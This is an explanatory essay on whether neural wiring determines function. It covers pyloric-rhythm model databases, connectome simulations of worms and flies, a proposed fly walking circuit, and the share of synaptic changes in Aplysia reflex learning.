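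A loop in the data does not show what generates the rhythm. *Rotational dynamics in motor cortex are consistent with a feedback controller* supports similar caution about the brain, because its trained artificial networks still produced rotation without any internal feedback connections, which raised the possibility that sensory feedback was responsible. Wandler and colleagues' model shows that connections alone are enough to produce a swimming rhythm, but not that a lamprey or a zebrafish does it that way. To separate the explanations, experimenters would have to intervene on the mechanism each one proposes. It would count against the network theory if the rhythm continued after they silenced the neurons that fire between the two main phases, and against the fatigue theory if bursts still ended on time after they blocked the currents that make cells tire.

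## From a wiring diagram to a working model

When a model of the lamprey's spinal cord fails to swim, nobody can be sure whether the modeller has left out a connection or something else. The stomatogastric ganglion of crabs and lobsters, a cluster of about 30 neurons that moves the muscles of the stomach, allows a cleaner test. Physiologists have identified its cells and most of the connections between them, which largely completes the first two steps of the four-step standard. They can therefore ask what a model needs besides the wiring diagram to produce the right behaviour.

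### The pyloric rhythm

The ganglion's pyloric rhythm squeezes the rear part of the stomach. In the American lobster it repeats about every 1.5 seconds, and three groups of neurons fire in turn:

1. One anterior burster (AB) neuron and two pyloric dilator (PD) neurons, which act as the pacemaker. Electrical junctions connect them, so they burst together.
2. The single lateral pyloric (LP) neuron.
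3. Five to eight pyloric (PY) neurons.

The AB neuron bursts without any input. While it and the PD neurons fire, they inhibit LP and the PY neurons. When the burst ends, the inhibition wears off and the inhibited cells rebound, firing because the inhibition has stopped. LP rebounds first because it receives mostly fast inhibition, which ends sooner than the mostly slow inhibition the PY neurons receive. The PY neurons then inhibit LP, and the next burst from AB and PD silences both LP and the PY neurons.

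Every chemical synapse in this diagram is inhibitory, so someone who had only the diagram couldn't work out why any of the cells fire. They would also need to know that AB bursts by itself and that the other cells rebound. Both properties depend on the currents in the cells' membranes.

### Twenty million versions of one diagram

In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) asked how precisely an animal has to set the strengths of its synapses and the properties of its cells. They kept the wiring diagram fixed and varied both. To make this manageable, they combined the pacemaker neurons into one model cell and the PY neurons into another, which left three cells and seven synapses.

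They gave each synapse a strength of 0, 3, 10, 30 or 100 nanosiemens (a unit of conductance), with an extra option of 1 for the three synapses onto PY. At 0 the synapse has no effect, and at 100 it almost completely controls the receiving cell's voltage while it is active. They also chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY. These differed in their densities of ion channels, the proteins that let current through the membrane, but each behaved like a real cell of its type in isolation. The number of combinations is

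5⁴ × 6³ × (5 × 5 × 6) = 20,250,000

Prinz and colleagues simulated all of them and compared the results with recordings from 99 lobsters. They called a rhythm "pyloric-like" if the cells burst in the right order, and "pyloric" if 15 measures, such as the length of the cycle and of each burst, also fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average.

| Result | Networks | Share of all |
|---|---|---|
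| Simulated | 20,250,000 | 100% |
| Pyloric-like | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| Pyloric | 452,516 | 2.2% |

Prinz and colleagues show two successful networks with almost the same rhythm, although every conductance they compare differs at least threefold. Across the 452,516 pyloric networks, six of the seven synapses took every value from 0 to 100 nanosiemens. The seventh, from LP to PY, exceeded 3 nanosiemens in only 0.1% of the networks, and it is weak in real animals too. Most synapses still varied over the whole range even when the researchers kept only networks within 10% of a chosen one on all 15 measures.

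Conversely, networks with identical synapses but different cells produced very different patterns. In one, LP fired steadily while the other cells stayed silent. In others, the bursts were irregular, or PY burst only in every second cycle. So even a wiring diagram that includes the strength of every connection doesn't determine the output.

The 2.2% figure depends on which values the modellers chose to try, so it doesn't estimate anything in nature. But nearly 98% of the combinations failed, so the values do matter. In an animal, a single synapse can have almost any strength as long as the rest of the circuit suits it.

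A model built from averages across animals can fail even when every measurement is correct. Suppose a rhythm appears only when the product of two conductances is close to 4. One animal has values of 1 and 4, another has 4 and 1, and both produce the rhythm. The averages are 2.5 and 2.5, with a product of 6.25, so a model that uses them won't produce the rhythm.

Lamb and Calabrese (2012), in *Small is beautiful*, describe a model that failed after careful measurement, though nobody knows whether averaging was the cause. Peter Getting, one of the physiologists behind the four-step standard, had built a model of the sea slug *Tritonia*'s swimming circuit that produced the swimming pattern. When Calin-Jageman and colleagues later updated it with newer measurements of the cells and synapses, the pattern disappeared. It returned when they restored Getting's values wherever the two sets differed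 significantly. They then searched the combinations of these values, and about 2% produced the pattern. They couldn't explain why the better-measured model failed, and conceded that the one that worked might not match the animal. Reproducing the output, the last step of the standard, is therefore weaker evidence for a model than it appears to be.

In *Models Wagging the Dog*, Nowotny and Rabinovich questioned whether the work of Prinz and colleagues, or any database of models, can show that real circuits vary so much. The simulations can only show that very different circuits would work. But physiologists have measured severalfold differences between animals in the currents of the same identified neuron. Lamb and Calabrese put the variation in cells and synapses at two- to fivefold, which is large but much less than the range in the models.

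Grashow and colleagues connected living neurons from the ganglion to a simulated one through artificial synapses. Different settings could produce similar rhythms, and the same settings sometimes produced very different rhythms because the living neurons differed. The central idea of *Compensation for Variable Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability by Circuit-Synaptic Interactions* (Grashow, Brookings and Marder, 2010) is that neurons adjust their channels and synapses to keep their activity near a target. This would explain how an animal finds one of the combinations that work.

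### One diagram, several rhythms

An animal's own chemistry also changes these values from moment to moment. Neuromodulators, such as dopamine, serotonin and many peptides (short chains of amino acids), bind to receptors on a neuron and start chemical reactions inside it. These reactions change the neuron's ion channels or the amount of transmitter it releases. A cell that was firing steadily may start firing in bursts, and a weak synapse may become strong, even though the anatomical connections stay the same.

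Prinz and colleagues note that the pyloric circuit produces many different patterns when experimenters apply different modulators. Their simulations show how this can happen. They kept the same three cells and changed only the strengths of the synapses, which produced a normal rhythm, several abnormal ones, and a rhythm in which PY fired before LP. In that last network, the pacemaker's slow synapse was strong onto LP and weak onto PY, while its fast synapse was weak onto LP and fairly strong onto PY. LP therefore took longer to recover than PY and fired second.

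Different chemical states can also lead to the same result. The ganglion produces a slower rhythm that moves the teeth inside the stomach. A neuron called MCN1 can start this rhythm by releasing modulators, but the peptide pyrokinin can produce a similar one without MCN1. Silencing MCN1 would stop the rhythm in the first state but not in the second.

A circuit with a given wiring diagram can behave in a range of ways, so predicting its behaviour requires knowing which modulators are present. Modulators could also help researchers choose between models. Two model networks that produce the same rhythm may respond differently when a modulator strengthens one current, so Prinz and colleagues suggest that requiring models to respond as the real circuit does would rule out many of their 452,516 candidates.

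### When a model works but nobody can see why

Prinz and colleagues knew every value in their networks and had computed what each network did, but in many cases they saw no obvious reason for its behaviour. The reversed rhythm is easier to understand because we can trace it to particular synapses and say what would change it back.

A detailed model can provide this kind of explanation if modellers use it for experiments. Greenberg and Manor (2005) did this for a puzzling feature of the pyloric rhythm in *Synaptic depression in conjunction with A-current channels promote phase constancy*. Neurons in circuits like this one keep roughly the same place in the cycle, or phase, when the rhythm speeds up or slows down. In the lobsters that Prinz and colleagues recorded, LP started to fire about 53% of the way through the cycle. At that phase, LP would start after 0.53 seconds in a one-second cycle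 and after 1.06 seconds in a two-second cycle. If the delay stayed at 0.53 seconds, LP would start only about a quarter of the way through the longer cycle.

Greenberg and Manor built a detailed model of the pyloric circuit and used it to test two mechanisms. In synaptic depression, a synapse weakens with use and recovers during pauses. The A-current is a brief potassium current that delays a cell's firing as the cell recovers from inhibition. They tuned the model so that neither mechanism alone kept the phase constant, and found that the two together did so over a wide range of cycle lengths. This is probably because a synapse has more time to recover in a slow cycle, so it inhibits the next cell more strongly. Stronger inhibition makes more of the A-current available, which delays the cell for longer.

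This shows that the two ingredients can work together, but not that a crab or lobster depends on them, because the modellers chose values at which each one failed alone. *Synaptic dynamics do not determine proper phase of activity*, a 2005 study of living cells in the same circuit, blocked all the chemical synapses and drove LP and PY with identical artificial ones. The two cells still fired with the proper relative timing, so the difference between them must come from their own membranes. But in *Short-term synaptic dynamics control the activity phase of neurons*, Martinez, Anwar and colleagues found that a crab neuron could keep a constant phase only if the inhibition lasted proportionally longer in longer cycles. Both findings can be true, because a cell's own currents can determine whether it fires before its neighbour while its synapses adjust the delay to the length of the cycle.

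Modellers also try to understand a circuit by removing detail. They simplified a detailed model of the ganglion's slower rhythm to three equations and later to two, so that they could plot its entire behaviour on a two-dimensional graph. Lamb and Calabrese describe a similar simplification by Nadim and colleagues, who showed experimentally that the synapse from LP back to the PD neurons steadies the rhythm, and used a model of just the pacemaker to work out how. The synapse delays the next burst if a disturbance has made it early, and brings it forward if it is late. Removing the synapse has no effect on the rhythm under normal conditions, so a necessity test would suggest that it does nothing.

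A reduced model can explain only the features it keeps from the full model, so it needs its own tests. Rubin and colleagues simplified a large model of the mammalian breathing network, then removed its inputs one after another, as experimenters had done by cutting away parts of a rat's brainstem. The model's rhythm went from three phases to two and then to one, as the rat's had.

### A complete map of the worm

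The stomatogastric ganglion is small enough to map with electrodes. For larger circuits, anatomists now slice nervous tissue very thinly, photograph it with an electron microscope and trace every cell. The resulting map of neurons and synapses is called a connectome. The first covered the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons.

Jeff Lichtman, Joshua Sanes and Joshua Morgan are among the best-known advocates of this work. The strong case for connectomes is that a neuron's inputs and outputs define its function better than anything else does, so researchers could derive what a nervous system computes from a full map of its connections. *Structural Properties of the Caenorhabditis elegans Neuronal Network* (2009) argues more cautiously that a wiring diagram is probably necessary for understanding function but may not be sufficient.

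Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of C. elegans*, tested the strong version. They used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded the other neurons' calcium levels, which rise when a neuron is active. Across 113 worms, they measured 23,427 pairs of neurons, about two thirds of all possible pairs in the head. By a strict statistical test, at least 1,314 pairs were functionally connected, meaning that activating one neuron reliably changed the activity of the other, directly or through neurons in between.

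They then simulated the same experiment from the connectome. They set the strength of each connection by its number of synapses, used gene expression to determine whether it was excitatory or inhibitory, and relied on common assumptions for the timing. Neurons with a direct anatomical connection were more likely than others to be functionally connected, and pairs with large predicted responses tended to have larger measured ones. But the overall match was poor. It scored below 0 on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than guessing the average response for every pair.

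Wrong connection strengths are unlikely to be the only reason the model matched the measurements poorly. Randi and colleagues tested this by adjusting every strength and sign to fit their measurements, without adding any connection missing from the connectome. The match improved but remained poor. They fitted a simplified version of the model, so a better fit might exist.

Neurons can also signal without synapses, by releasing peptides and other transmitters that drift through the surrounding fluid and act on any cell with the right receptor. A map of synapses doesn't show this extrasynaptic signalling. Randi and colleagues studied it in mutant worms with a defect in the release of these substances. In normal worms, activating a neuron called RID produced strong responses in three types of cell to which it has no direct connection. The shortest anatomical routes from RID to these cells run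 through synapses that appear in only one of four mapped worms. In the mutants, the responses were weaker or absent.

Of the 1,314 functional connections, 53 met a strict test for depending entirely on extrasynaptic signals. This is a minimum, because many pairs probably use both synaptic and extrasynaptic signals. The mutants matched the connectome better than normal worms did, as one would expect if they lacked some of the unmapped signals. They still matched it poorly, so extrasynaptic signalling explains only part of the mismatch. Plasticity, modulators and the worm's internal state may also contribute. The worms were immobilised, and the results might differ in animals that can move. Peptides may also act faster in a worm than in a mammal, because they have a shorter distance to drift.

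### Simulating a fly's brain

The fruit fly *Drosophila* has a much larger brain than the worm, but a simulation of it has done better. In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) modelled about 127,400 neurons, which all follow the same simple rule. Each neuron's voltage drifts towards a resting value of −52 millivolts, and incoming spikes push it up or down. If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires and resets. The size of each push is proportional to the number of synapses in the connection, and its direction depends on the transmitter the sending neuron probably uses.

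That constant was the only value Shiu and colleagues were free to adjust. They took the other electrical properties from earlier work on flies. With these values, about 160 excitatory synapses have to act on a resting neuron at once to make it fire.

The researchers first activated the simulated neurons that detect sugar. A real fly responds to sugar by extending its proboscis, the tube it eats with, and in the simulation a motor neuron that lifts the proboscis fired every time. When they randomly shuffled the strengths of the connections, that neuron fired in only one of 100 simulations. The response therefore depends on the fly's actual wiring.

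For a broader test, Shiu and colleagues activated 106 types of neuron one at a time, both in the model and, using light, in real flies. The model predicted that 11 types would extend the proboscis. Ten of them did, as did four others that the model had not predicted. The model was right for about 95% of the types, but answering "no" every time would have been right for 87%, since only 14 types extended the proboscis. The model's positive predictions are more impressive, because ten of the 11 were right, whereas types chosen at random would have extended the proboscis about 13% of the time. Of all 164 predictions that the team could check, 91% were correct, or 84% excluding this experiment.

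Some of the correct predictions would have been hard to make by looking at the map. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antenna connect directly to a neuron that triggers grooming, the first through 103 synapses and the second through 78. In the simulation, only the first group activated the grooming neuron strongly, and recordings from flies confirmed this. The second group also excites three cells that probably inhibit the grooming neuron. When Shiu and colleagues silenced those three cells in the model, the second group could activate the grooming neuron, though they had not yet tried this in a fly.

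The model's errors are also informative. No neuron in the model fires unless something drives it, so activating an inhibitory neuron on its own has no effect. In a real brain, an inhibitory neuron can silence another inhibitory neuron, allowing a third to fire. This may be how a neuron called Phantom triggers extension of the proboscis. The model also failed for Usnea, a neuron that seems to act through peptides.

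The model's record doesn't contradict the poor result in worms, because a wiring diagram can be good enough to answer easier questions but inadequate for harder ones. Shiu and colleagues mostly wanted to know whether a neuron would respond or a movement would occur, in pathways that run from a known sense organ to a known motor neuron. Randi and colleagues had the harder task of predicting the size of the response for pairs of neurons all over the head.

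### A circuit for walking

For over a century after Graham Brown's experiments on cats, nobody could identify the cells that produce the walking rhythm in any animal. Pugliese, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Connectome simulations identify a central pattern generator circuit for fly walking*, looked for them in a connectome of the fly's nerve cord, its counterpart of the spinal cord. Their model has 4,604 neurons that control the front legs. They took the connections and the number of synapses in each from the connectome, and used the predicted transmitters to determine whether each connection was excitatory or inhibitory.

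The map doesn't show how readily each cell fires or how quickly it responds. Pugliese and colleagues drew these values, four per neuron, at random from plausible ranges instead of fitting them to data. They ran the simulation, then drew new values and ran it again, up to 1,024 times. No model neuron could burst by itself.

They activated 933 excitatory neurons that carry commands from the brain, one at a time, and only 37 produced a clearly rhythmic output in the leg's motor neurons. One of the best was DNg100, which earlier work had shown can make a headless fly walk. The researchers then removed neurons from the model one by one, keeping each removal only if the rhythm survived. In 62% of the runs, the same three neurons were left, and they form a loop:

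1. DNg100 excites a neuron called E1.
2. E1 excites E2.
3. E2 excites an inhibitory neuron, I1.
4. I1 silences both E1 and E2, loses its own input and stops firing, and the cycle starts again.

The delays in this loop determine its speed. In the simplest version, E1 excites E2, E2 excites I1, I1 inhibits E1, and all three respond with the same time constant τ. Inhibition reverses the signal, which counts as half a cycle, so the lags of the three cells have to supply the other half, or 60° each. This gives a frequency at the start of oscillation of

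f = √3 / (2πτ)

With a time constant τ of 20 milliseconds, the frequency f is about 14 cycles a second. Real flies take about 7 to 15 steps a second, and the full model's rhythm was in roughly the same range. But this match depends partly on the time constants the modellers chose, not only on the wiring.

In the full model, silencing either E1 or E2 abolished the rhythm, but silencing I1 did not, because other inhibitory neurons could take over. A connectome from a second fly gave a similar result, with E1, E2, another excitatory neuron and a different inhibitory one.

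Pugliese and colleagues tested two predictions in headless flies. Stimulating DNg100 more strongly made the legs step faster, as in the full model but not the three-neuron version. Stimulating DNb08, a little-studied type of neuron, made the legs move rhythmically, as if searching for the ground. These results support using the model to predict what commands from the brain do. The researchers couldn't test the three-neuron circuit itself because they lacked the genetic tools to silence E1 and E2 separately. The model also failed to coordinate the left and right legs or activate some muscles that a walking fly probably uses.

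A second group, led by Salil Bidaye, started with experiments and then turned to the connectome. According to *Central versus peripheral neural control of a coordinated walking pattern in Drosophila*, each leg has its own pattern generator, whose rhythm emerges when the fly receives less sensation from its legs. The group used these results to narrow its search of the connectome and identified five neurons. Only one of them is also in the three-neuron circuit, according to The Transmitter's *Long-sought walking circuit found in fruit flies*. Bidaye's circuit connects to cells that inhibit the opposite side, which might explain how left and right legs alternate. Both methods could have missed something. Ronald Calabrese pointed out that Bidaye's group had looked only at direct connections between the brain's commands and neurons in the cord.

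Rune Berg told The Transmitter that the three-neuron circuit goes against the half-centre model, because no two groups of cells in the circuit inhibit each other. If the circuit is right, inhibition still ends each burst, but it comes from a cell that the burst has excited.

### Whether structure predicts function

These studies make a good case for using connectomes to find candidates to test. DNg100 connects to more than 1,400 cells in the nerve cord, and Pugliese and colleagues could hardly have tested them all in flies. In *Building a connectome constrained model of the fruit fly visual system*, Turaga reports similar success, with predictions that agreed with measurements in 26 studies of motion vision. Turaga still considers it an open question how much connectivity alone can reveal about what neurons compute.

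The case is weaker when modellers train a network until it behaves correctly. In 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems announced that it had "uploaded" a fly's brain and released a video of it controlling a simulated body. Bing Wen Brunton, who worked on the walking model, had already begun connecting a simulated worm's connectome to the body of a fly, and published the results two weeks later in response. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* describes how Brunton's team trained an artificial network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into movements of the fly's legs. The fly walked, although a worm's nervous system contains no instructions for using legs.

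The training had evidently supplied what the wiring lacked. Eon had also used training to connect its simulated brain to its body, so the video isn't evidence that the fly's connectome was responsible for the walking. Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study and is now Eon's head of engineering, accepted that the result was not a full copy of a fly. Modellers can check whether the connectome matters by repeating the work with a randomly connected network. If that network walks just as well, the connectome doesn't explain the walking. Shiu's earlier model passed a similar test, because shuffling its connections abolished its response to sugar.

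Some theorists doubt that all the missing biological detail matters. *How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?* (Whittington and Dorrell, 2026) bases its argument on a distinction between details that limit which algorithms a brain can use and details that merely help it run them. In a computer, the amount of memory limits the algorithm, while the chemical treatment of the silicon only makes the chip work. Whittington and Dorrell put ion channels, and in most cases spikes, in the second category. Simple models that leave these out have predicted the responses of single neurons, such as those in the circuit that tracks which way a fly is facing.

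The pyloric networks partly support this view. If hundreds of thousands of combinations of channels and synapses produce the same rhythm, a good general account of the rhythm can't depend on any one of them. But the details affect how a network responds to change. Two lobsters with the same rhythm may respond differently to a drug that blocks one current, and nobody could predict which would keep its rhythm without measuring their cells. Whittington and Dorrell also concede that their thesis is far from proven, because testing it requires knowing what a circuit computes and which algorithm it uses, and researchers often know neither in areas such as vision.

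## Which changes cause reflex learning in the sea slug Aplysia

A connectome records an animal's connections at one moment, so it can't show what changes when the animal learns. The most famous search for such a change was in *Aplysia*, a large sea slug that pulls in its gill when touched. Eric Kandel and colleagues traced learning in this reflex to the synapses from sensory neurons to motor neurons, and in 2000 Kandel shared a Nobel Prize for showing that changes in synapses are central to learning and memory. Bickle and other reductionist philosophers treat the work as a model for explaining behaviour in terms of molecules.

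The evidence from this work that strengthening these synapses is a cause of the learning is very good. People also conclude that the strengthening explains the learning, which would require the synapses to account for most of the change in behaviour. Laboratories that measured how much of the reflex these synapses carry got figures from about 5% to about a third.

### The reflex and how it changes

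*Aplysia* breathes through a gill on its back and expels water through a fleshy spout called the siphon. When something touches the siphon, the animal withdraws both. Its nervous system suits this kind of research because it has only about 20,000 neurons, some up to a millimetre across (Zhao, Wang and Martin, 2009, *Preparation of Aplysia Sensory-motor Neuronal Cell Cultures*).

A group of sensory neurons called the LE cluster responds to touch on the siphon. As in the knee jerk, these neurons synapse directly on the motor neurons, which here move the gill and siphon. They also reach these motor neurons indirectly, by exciting interneurons.

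If an experimenter touches the siphon lightly again and again, the animal withdraws less each time, which is habituation. After a shock to the tail, it withdraws more strongly than before, which is sensitisation. A shock can also restore a habituated reflex, which physiologists call dishabituation.

In classical conditioning, the experimenter taps the siphon just before each shock. The animal later withdraws further from the tap than it would if the taps and shocks had come minutes apart. Shocks sensitise the reflex whenever they come, so only this extra withdrawal shows that the animal has associated the tap with the shock.

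The simplest explanation of the gill's response is the Kupfermann–Kandel model, which Leonard and Edstrom describe in a review of tests of it. In this model, direct connections from the LE cluster to six gill motor neurons are enough to account for the withdrawal. If the model is correct, any learning must change these connections or the cells at either end.

### From serotonin to a stronger synapse

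Kandel's group first studied habituation. In 1970 they removed the abdominal ganglion, the cluster of neurons that controls the reflex, with a patch of siphon skin still attached. As they stimulated the skin repeatedly, the response in a gill motor neuron shrank. Later work showed that the sensory neurons were releasing less transmitter.

In sensitisation, the sensory neurons release more. Kandel and colleagues explain this with a chain of events:

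1. The shock excites sensory neurons in the tail, which excite a set of interneurons. These release serotonin and other transmitters onto the siphon's sensory neurons.
2. Serotonin binds to receptors on a sensory neuron and activates an enzyme, adenylyl cyclase, which makes a messenger molecule called cAMP.
3. cAMP activates a second enzyme, protein kinase A (PKA).
4. PKA closes some of the potassium channels that normally help to end a spike.
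5. The neuron's next spikes last longer, so more calcium enters the cell.
6. The extra calcium makes the cell release more of its transmitter, glutamate, and the motor neuron responds more strongly to the same touch.

Classical conditioning also depends on timing. If a tap makes the sensory neuron fire about half a second before the serotonin arrives, calcium from those spikes primes the adenylyl cyclase, which then makes more cAMP than it would with serotonin alone. Only neurons that have just fired get this boost, so the output of a single enzyme depends on whether the tap came before the shock.

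The chain doesn't cover every case. Braha, Dale and colleagues (1990), in *Second messengers involved in the two processes of presynaptic facilitation*, found that longer spikes have the most effect at a synapse that repeated use hasn't weakened. A habituated synapse recovers mainly by a second process. According to *Decline in the Recovery from Synaptic Depression in Heavier Aplysia*, dishabituation requires a different enzyme, protein kinase C, in the sensory neuron.

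Much of the molecular detail comes from cell culture. Experimenters take one sensory neuron and one motor neuron from the animal, let them form a synapse in a dish, and add serotonin in place of the interneurons. The synapse weakens when the sensory neuron fires repeatedly, and serotonin strengthens it again. Because the dish contains only these two cells, no other part of the circuit can cause these changes. But the experiments show only what the synapse can do in a dish. Experimenters also usually made the sensory neuron fire 5 to 12 spikes, whereas a real tap on the siphon produces about three.

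Studies of trained animals support the same conclusion. Castellucci, Frost and colleagues, in *Cell and molecular analysis of long-term sensitization in Aplysia*, found that the response at these synapses was 2.2 times as large in animals with long-term sensitisation as in controls. For a related reflex, *Aging in Sensory and Motor Neurons Results in Learning Failure in Aplysia* reports that shocks to the tail strengthened the synapses of mature animals but not of old ones. These findings are correlations, and training or old age could have changed much else in the nervous system.

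### Blocking the change while the animal learns

To test whether synaptic changes are necessary for learning, researchers have to prevent them during training and see whether the animal still learns. Antonov, Antonova, Kandel and colleagues (2003) did this in *Activity-Dependent Presynaptic Facilitation and Hebbian LTP Are Both Required and Interact*. They pinned out the siphon, tail and nervous system in a dish so they could record from single neurons while the siphon still moved. In each of 12 trials, they tapped the siphon half a second before shocking the tail. They gave other preparations the same taps and shocks, but 2.5 minutes apart.

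Only about five to eight LE sensory neurons and two or three siphon motor neurons contribute to the movement the researchers measured, so they could inject a large share of the cells involved. In some preparations they injected three to six sensory neurons with a PKA blocker. In others they injected two or three motor neurons with BAPTA, which binds calcium. By the final test, 45 minutes after training, each treatment had eliminated the advantage of paired over unpaired training.

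When they injected only one neuron, the siphon's response was conditioned normally, but the synapse they recorded from that neuron no longer showed the extra strengthening. This is good evidence that the injections did not harm the preparation as a whole and that they acted locally, more precisely than the interventions in most experiments on behaviour.

The result with the motor neurons supports David Glanzman's view, which he had argued since the early 1990s, that learning also changes the receiving side of the synapse. His laboratory had shown in cultured neurons that the synapse undergoes long-term potentiation, a lasting increase in strength, if the sensory neuron fires while the motor neuron is already excited. BAPTA in the motor neuron prevents this. The laboratory later found that dishabituation also depends on calcium in the motor neuron and on changes in its glutamate receptors.

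Glanzman has complained that "the biases of some investigators" obscured this work. Parker agrees, and points out that Kandel's Nobel lecture didn't mention changes in the motor neurons. The complaint seems fair about the lecture, but within about two years Kandel and colleagues had published direct evidence for Glanzman's mechanism and cited the earlier experiments.

They also found that the two mechanisms are connected. BAPTA in the motor neuron prevented some of the changes in the sensory neuron's membrane, although these motor neurons have no known synapses onto other neurons. Antonov and colleagues suggest that calcium in the motor neuron triggers a chemical signal that travels back across the synapse. If they are right, Kandel's and Glanzman's accounts are compatible.

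Even these injections didn't isolate the direct synapses between the sensory and motor neurons. A PKA blocker acts throughout a sensory neuron, including at its connections to interneurons and to motor neurons outside the ganglion. BAPTA can affect every input to a motor neuron, including those from interneurons. The experiment shows that conditioning needs PKA in these sensory neurons and calcium in these motor neurons, but not how much of the change takes place at the direct synapses. These wider effects also help explain how the injections could abolish conditioning even though the direct synapses carry only part of the reflex.

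The correlations leave the same question open. Preparations whose recorded synapse grew more also tended to withdraw further, with a correlation of 0.355. The square of this correlation implies that synaptic growth accounts statistically for about 13% of the variation in withdrawal. The true link is probably stronger, because each recording sampled only one of 10 to 24 possible pairs of cells. The motor neuron's firing, which sums the effects of all its inputs, correlated more strongly with withdrawal, at 0.694, and accounts statistically for about 48% of the variation.

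### How much of the reflex these synapses carry

Three groups tried to measure the direct pathway's share of the reflex, and they did it in different ways.

Trudeau and Castellucci (1992), in *Contribution of polysynaptic pathways in the mediation and plasticity*, raised the concentration of ions such as calcium and magnesium around the ganglion, which makes interneurons harder to fire. Any input that still reaches the motor neurons should come directly from sensory neurons. They estimated that this direct pathway supplies about 25% of the input.

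Antonov, Kandel and Hawkins (1999), in *The Contribution of Facilitation of Monosynaptic PSPs to Dishabituation and Sensitization*, recorded from the neurons of the pinned-out siphon as it moved. They estimated that the synapses from LE neurons to the siphon's central motor neurons produce about one third of the movement.

Parker attributes 55% of the reflex to the direct synapses and the rest to interneurons. Kandel's group repeated the estimate of one third in 2003 and attributed the rest to interneurons, unidentified sensory neurons, and motor neurons outside the ganglion. Parker's figure is more favourable to Kandel than Kandel's own, since it would mean the direct synapses account for most of the reflex.

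Shares at different stages of a reflex are easy to confuse. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the direct synapses supplied 55% of the drive to the central motor neurons, and that those motor neurons produced 60% of the movement. The synapses would then account for 0.55 × 0.60 = 33% of the reflex. Both 55% and one third could therefore be correct, the first as a share of the drive to the motor neurons and the second as a share of the whole reflex.

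*The synapse between LE sensory neurons and gill motoneurons* (Hickie and colleagues, 1997) gives the lowest estimate. The researchers stained the ganglion with a voltage-sensitive dye, touched the siphon lightly and counted the active LE neurons and their spikes. In five preparations, a touch activated a median of five LE neurons, with a median of 1.6 spikes each. They compared the effect of LE spikes on a gill motor neuron with the effect of the whole touch, and estimated that LE neurons supply about 5% of the motor neuron's response. They concluded that the LE neurons' contribution is doubtful, and that this undermines the use of the synapse as a model for the behaviour.

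| | Stimulus or method | What the share refers to | Direct share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trudeau and Castellucci | Interneurons suppressed | Input from all sensory neurons | About 25% |
| Antonov and colleagues, 1999 | Siphon tap | Movement of the siphon | About 33% |
| Hickie and colleagues | Light touch | Response of gill motor neurons | About 5% |

The strength of the touch probably explains much of the difference. Five neurons firing 1.6 spikes each produce about eight spikes in total, whereas five to eight neurons firing three spikes each, as in the conditioning experiments, produce 15 to 24. Hickie and colleagues also recorded from the siphon nerve and found other neurons that respond quickly to very light touch. A light touch would excite mainly those neurons, and a firmer one would also excite more of the LE cluster.

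The three groups also measured different things. The 25% estimate, made with interneurons suppressed, includes direct input from any sensory neuron, while the other two include only input from LE neurons. One group measured siphon movement, and another measured voltage in neurons that move the gill. An average of the three figures would therefore have no clear meaning.

Kandel's group accepted that the unidentified sensory neurons matter. In *A Simplified Preparation for Relating Cellular Events to Behavior*, Frost, Kaplan and colleagues (1997) found that LE neurons and sensory neurons with lower thresholds both contribute substantially to the reflex. Both kinds changed in similar ways with use. This partly answers Hickie and colleagues, because an LE synapse could be a good model for how the other synapses change even if it contributes little to the response to a light touch.

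### From a share of the reflex to a share of the learning

Suppose that the direct synapses carry a share s of the reflex before training, and that training multiplies their strength by k. If the contributions of all the pathways simply add up, and nothing else changes, the reflex grows by

s × (k − 1)

The table uses the 2.2-fold growth that Castellucci and colleagues measured and sets the size of the withdrawal before training at 100. The last column shows how much of the change would need another explanation if the animal's withdrawal doubled.

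| Direct share before training | Withdrawal after training | Change left to explain if withdrawal doubles |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 106 | 94 |
| 25% | 130 | 70 |
| 33% | 140 | 60 |
| 55% | 166 | 34 |

In every row, the synapses are a cause of the learning, because the animal would withdraw less if they hadn't grown. But none of the rows fully explains a doubling.

However, a pathway's share of the reflex can differ from its share of the learning. Suppose the synapses that carry a third of the reflex grow 2.2-fold. If no other pathway changes, the withdrawal grows by 40%, and these synapses account for all of the learning. If every pathway grows 2.2-fold, they account for only a third of it. So the synapses' share of the reflex can't by itself prove or refute Kandel's account. Researchers also have to measure what changes elsewhere in the circuit.

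Physiologists have also found changes outside the direct synapses between sensory and motor neurons. Antonov, Kandel and Hawkins concluded in 1999 that sensitisation and dishabituation involve multiple mechanisms, including the strengthening of these synapses. Conditioning also makes the sensory neurons fire more in response to the same tap. Other physiologists found that stimulating a motor neuron made the gill withdraw more after conditioning, so something had changed beyond the sensory neuron's synapse.

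Castellucci and colleagues called the direct synapses "one cellular locus" of the memory for sensitisation, and in 2003 Kandel's group wrote that changes at these synapses contribute importantly to conditioning. The evidence supports both statements. The stronger claim that the learning has been explained is more common in other people's summaries than in these papers.

### What the interneurons do

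In 1981 Hawkins, Castellucci and Kandel described the interneurons of the reflex and called their circuitry "forbidding in its complexity". They couldn't say what many of the cells were for. Parker notes that researchers later studied these cells far less than the direct synapses, and suggests that they chose the part more likely to give results.

Lieb and Frost (1997), in *Realistic Simulation of the Aplysia Siphon-Withdrawal Reflex Circuit*, built a computer model of the best-known part of the circuit, with three kinds of interneuron and one siphon motor neuron. They used recordings from 98 preparations to match each model cell and synapse to the real one. They did not adjust the values after that, so comparing the model with the real circuit was a fair test.

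A real siphon motor neuron responds to a brief touch with a quick burst of spikes, then slower firing that continues long after the touch. The model produced much the same pattern. Lieb and Frost then deleted parts of the model, which is hard to do in an animal because most of these interneurons have several copies.

Without the direct pathway, the model's motor neuron lost part of its first burst, but how long it fired overall depended on the interneurons. The most important were cells called L29, which excite the motor neuron quickly at first and then with a slow response that lasts for seconds. Another type, L30, reduces the excitation. Strong stimuli overcame part of this effect, so L30 no longer shortened the motor neuron's firing. Removing a third type, L34, made little difference.

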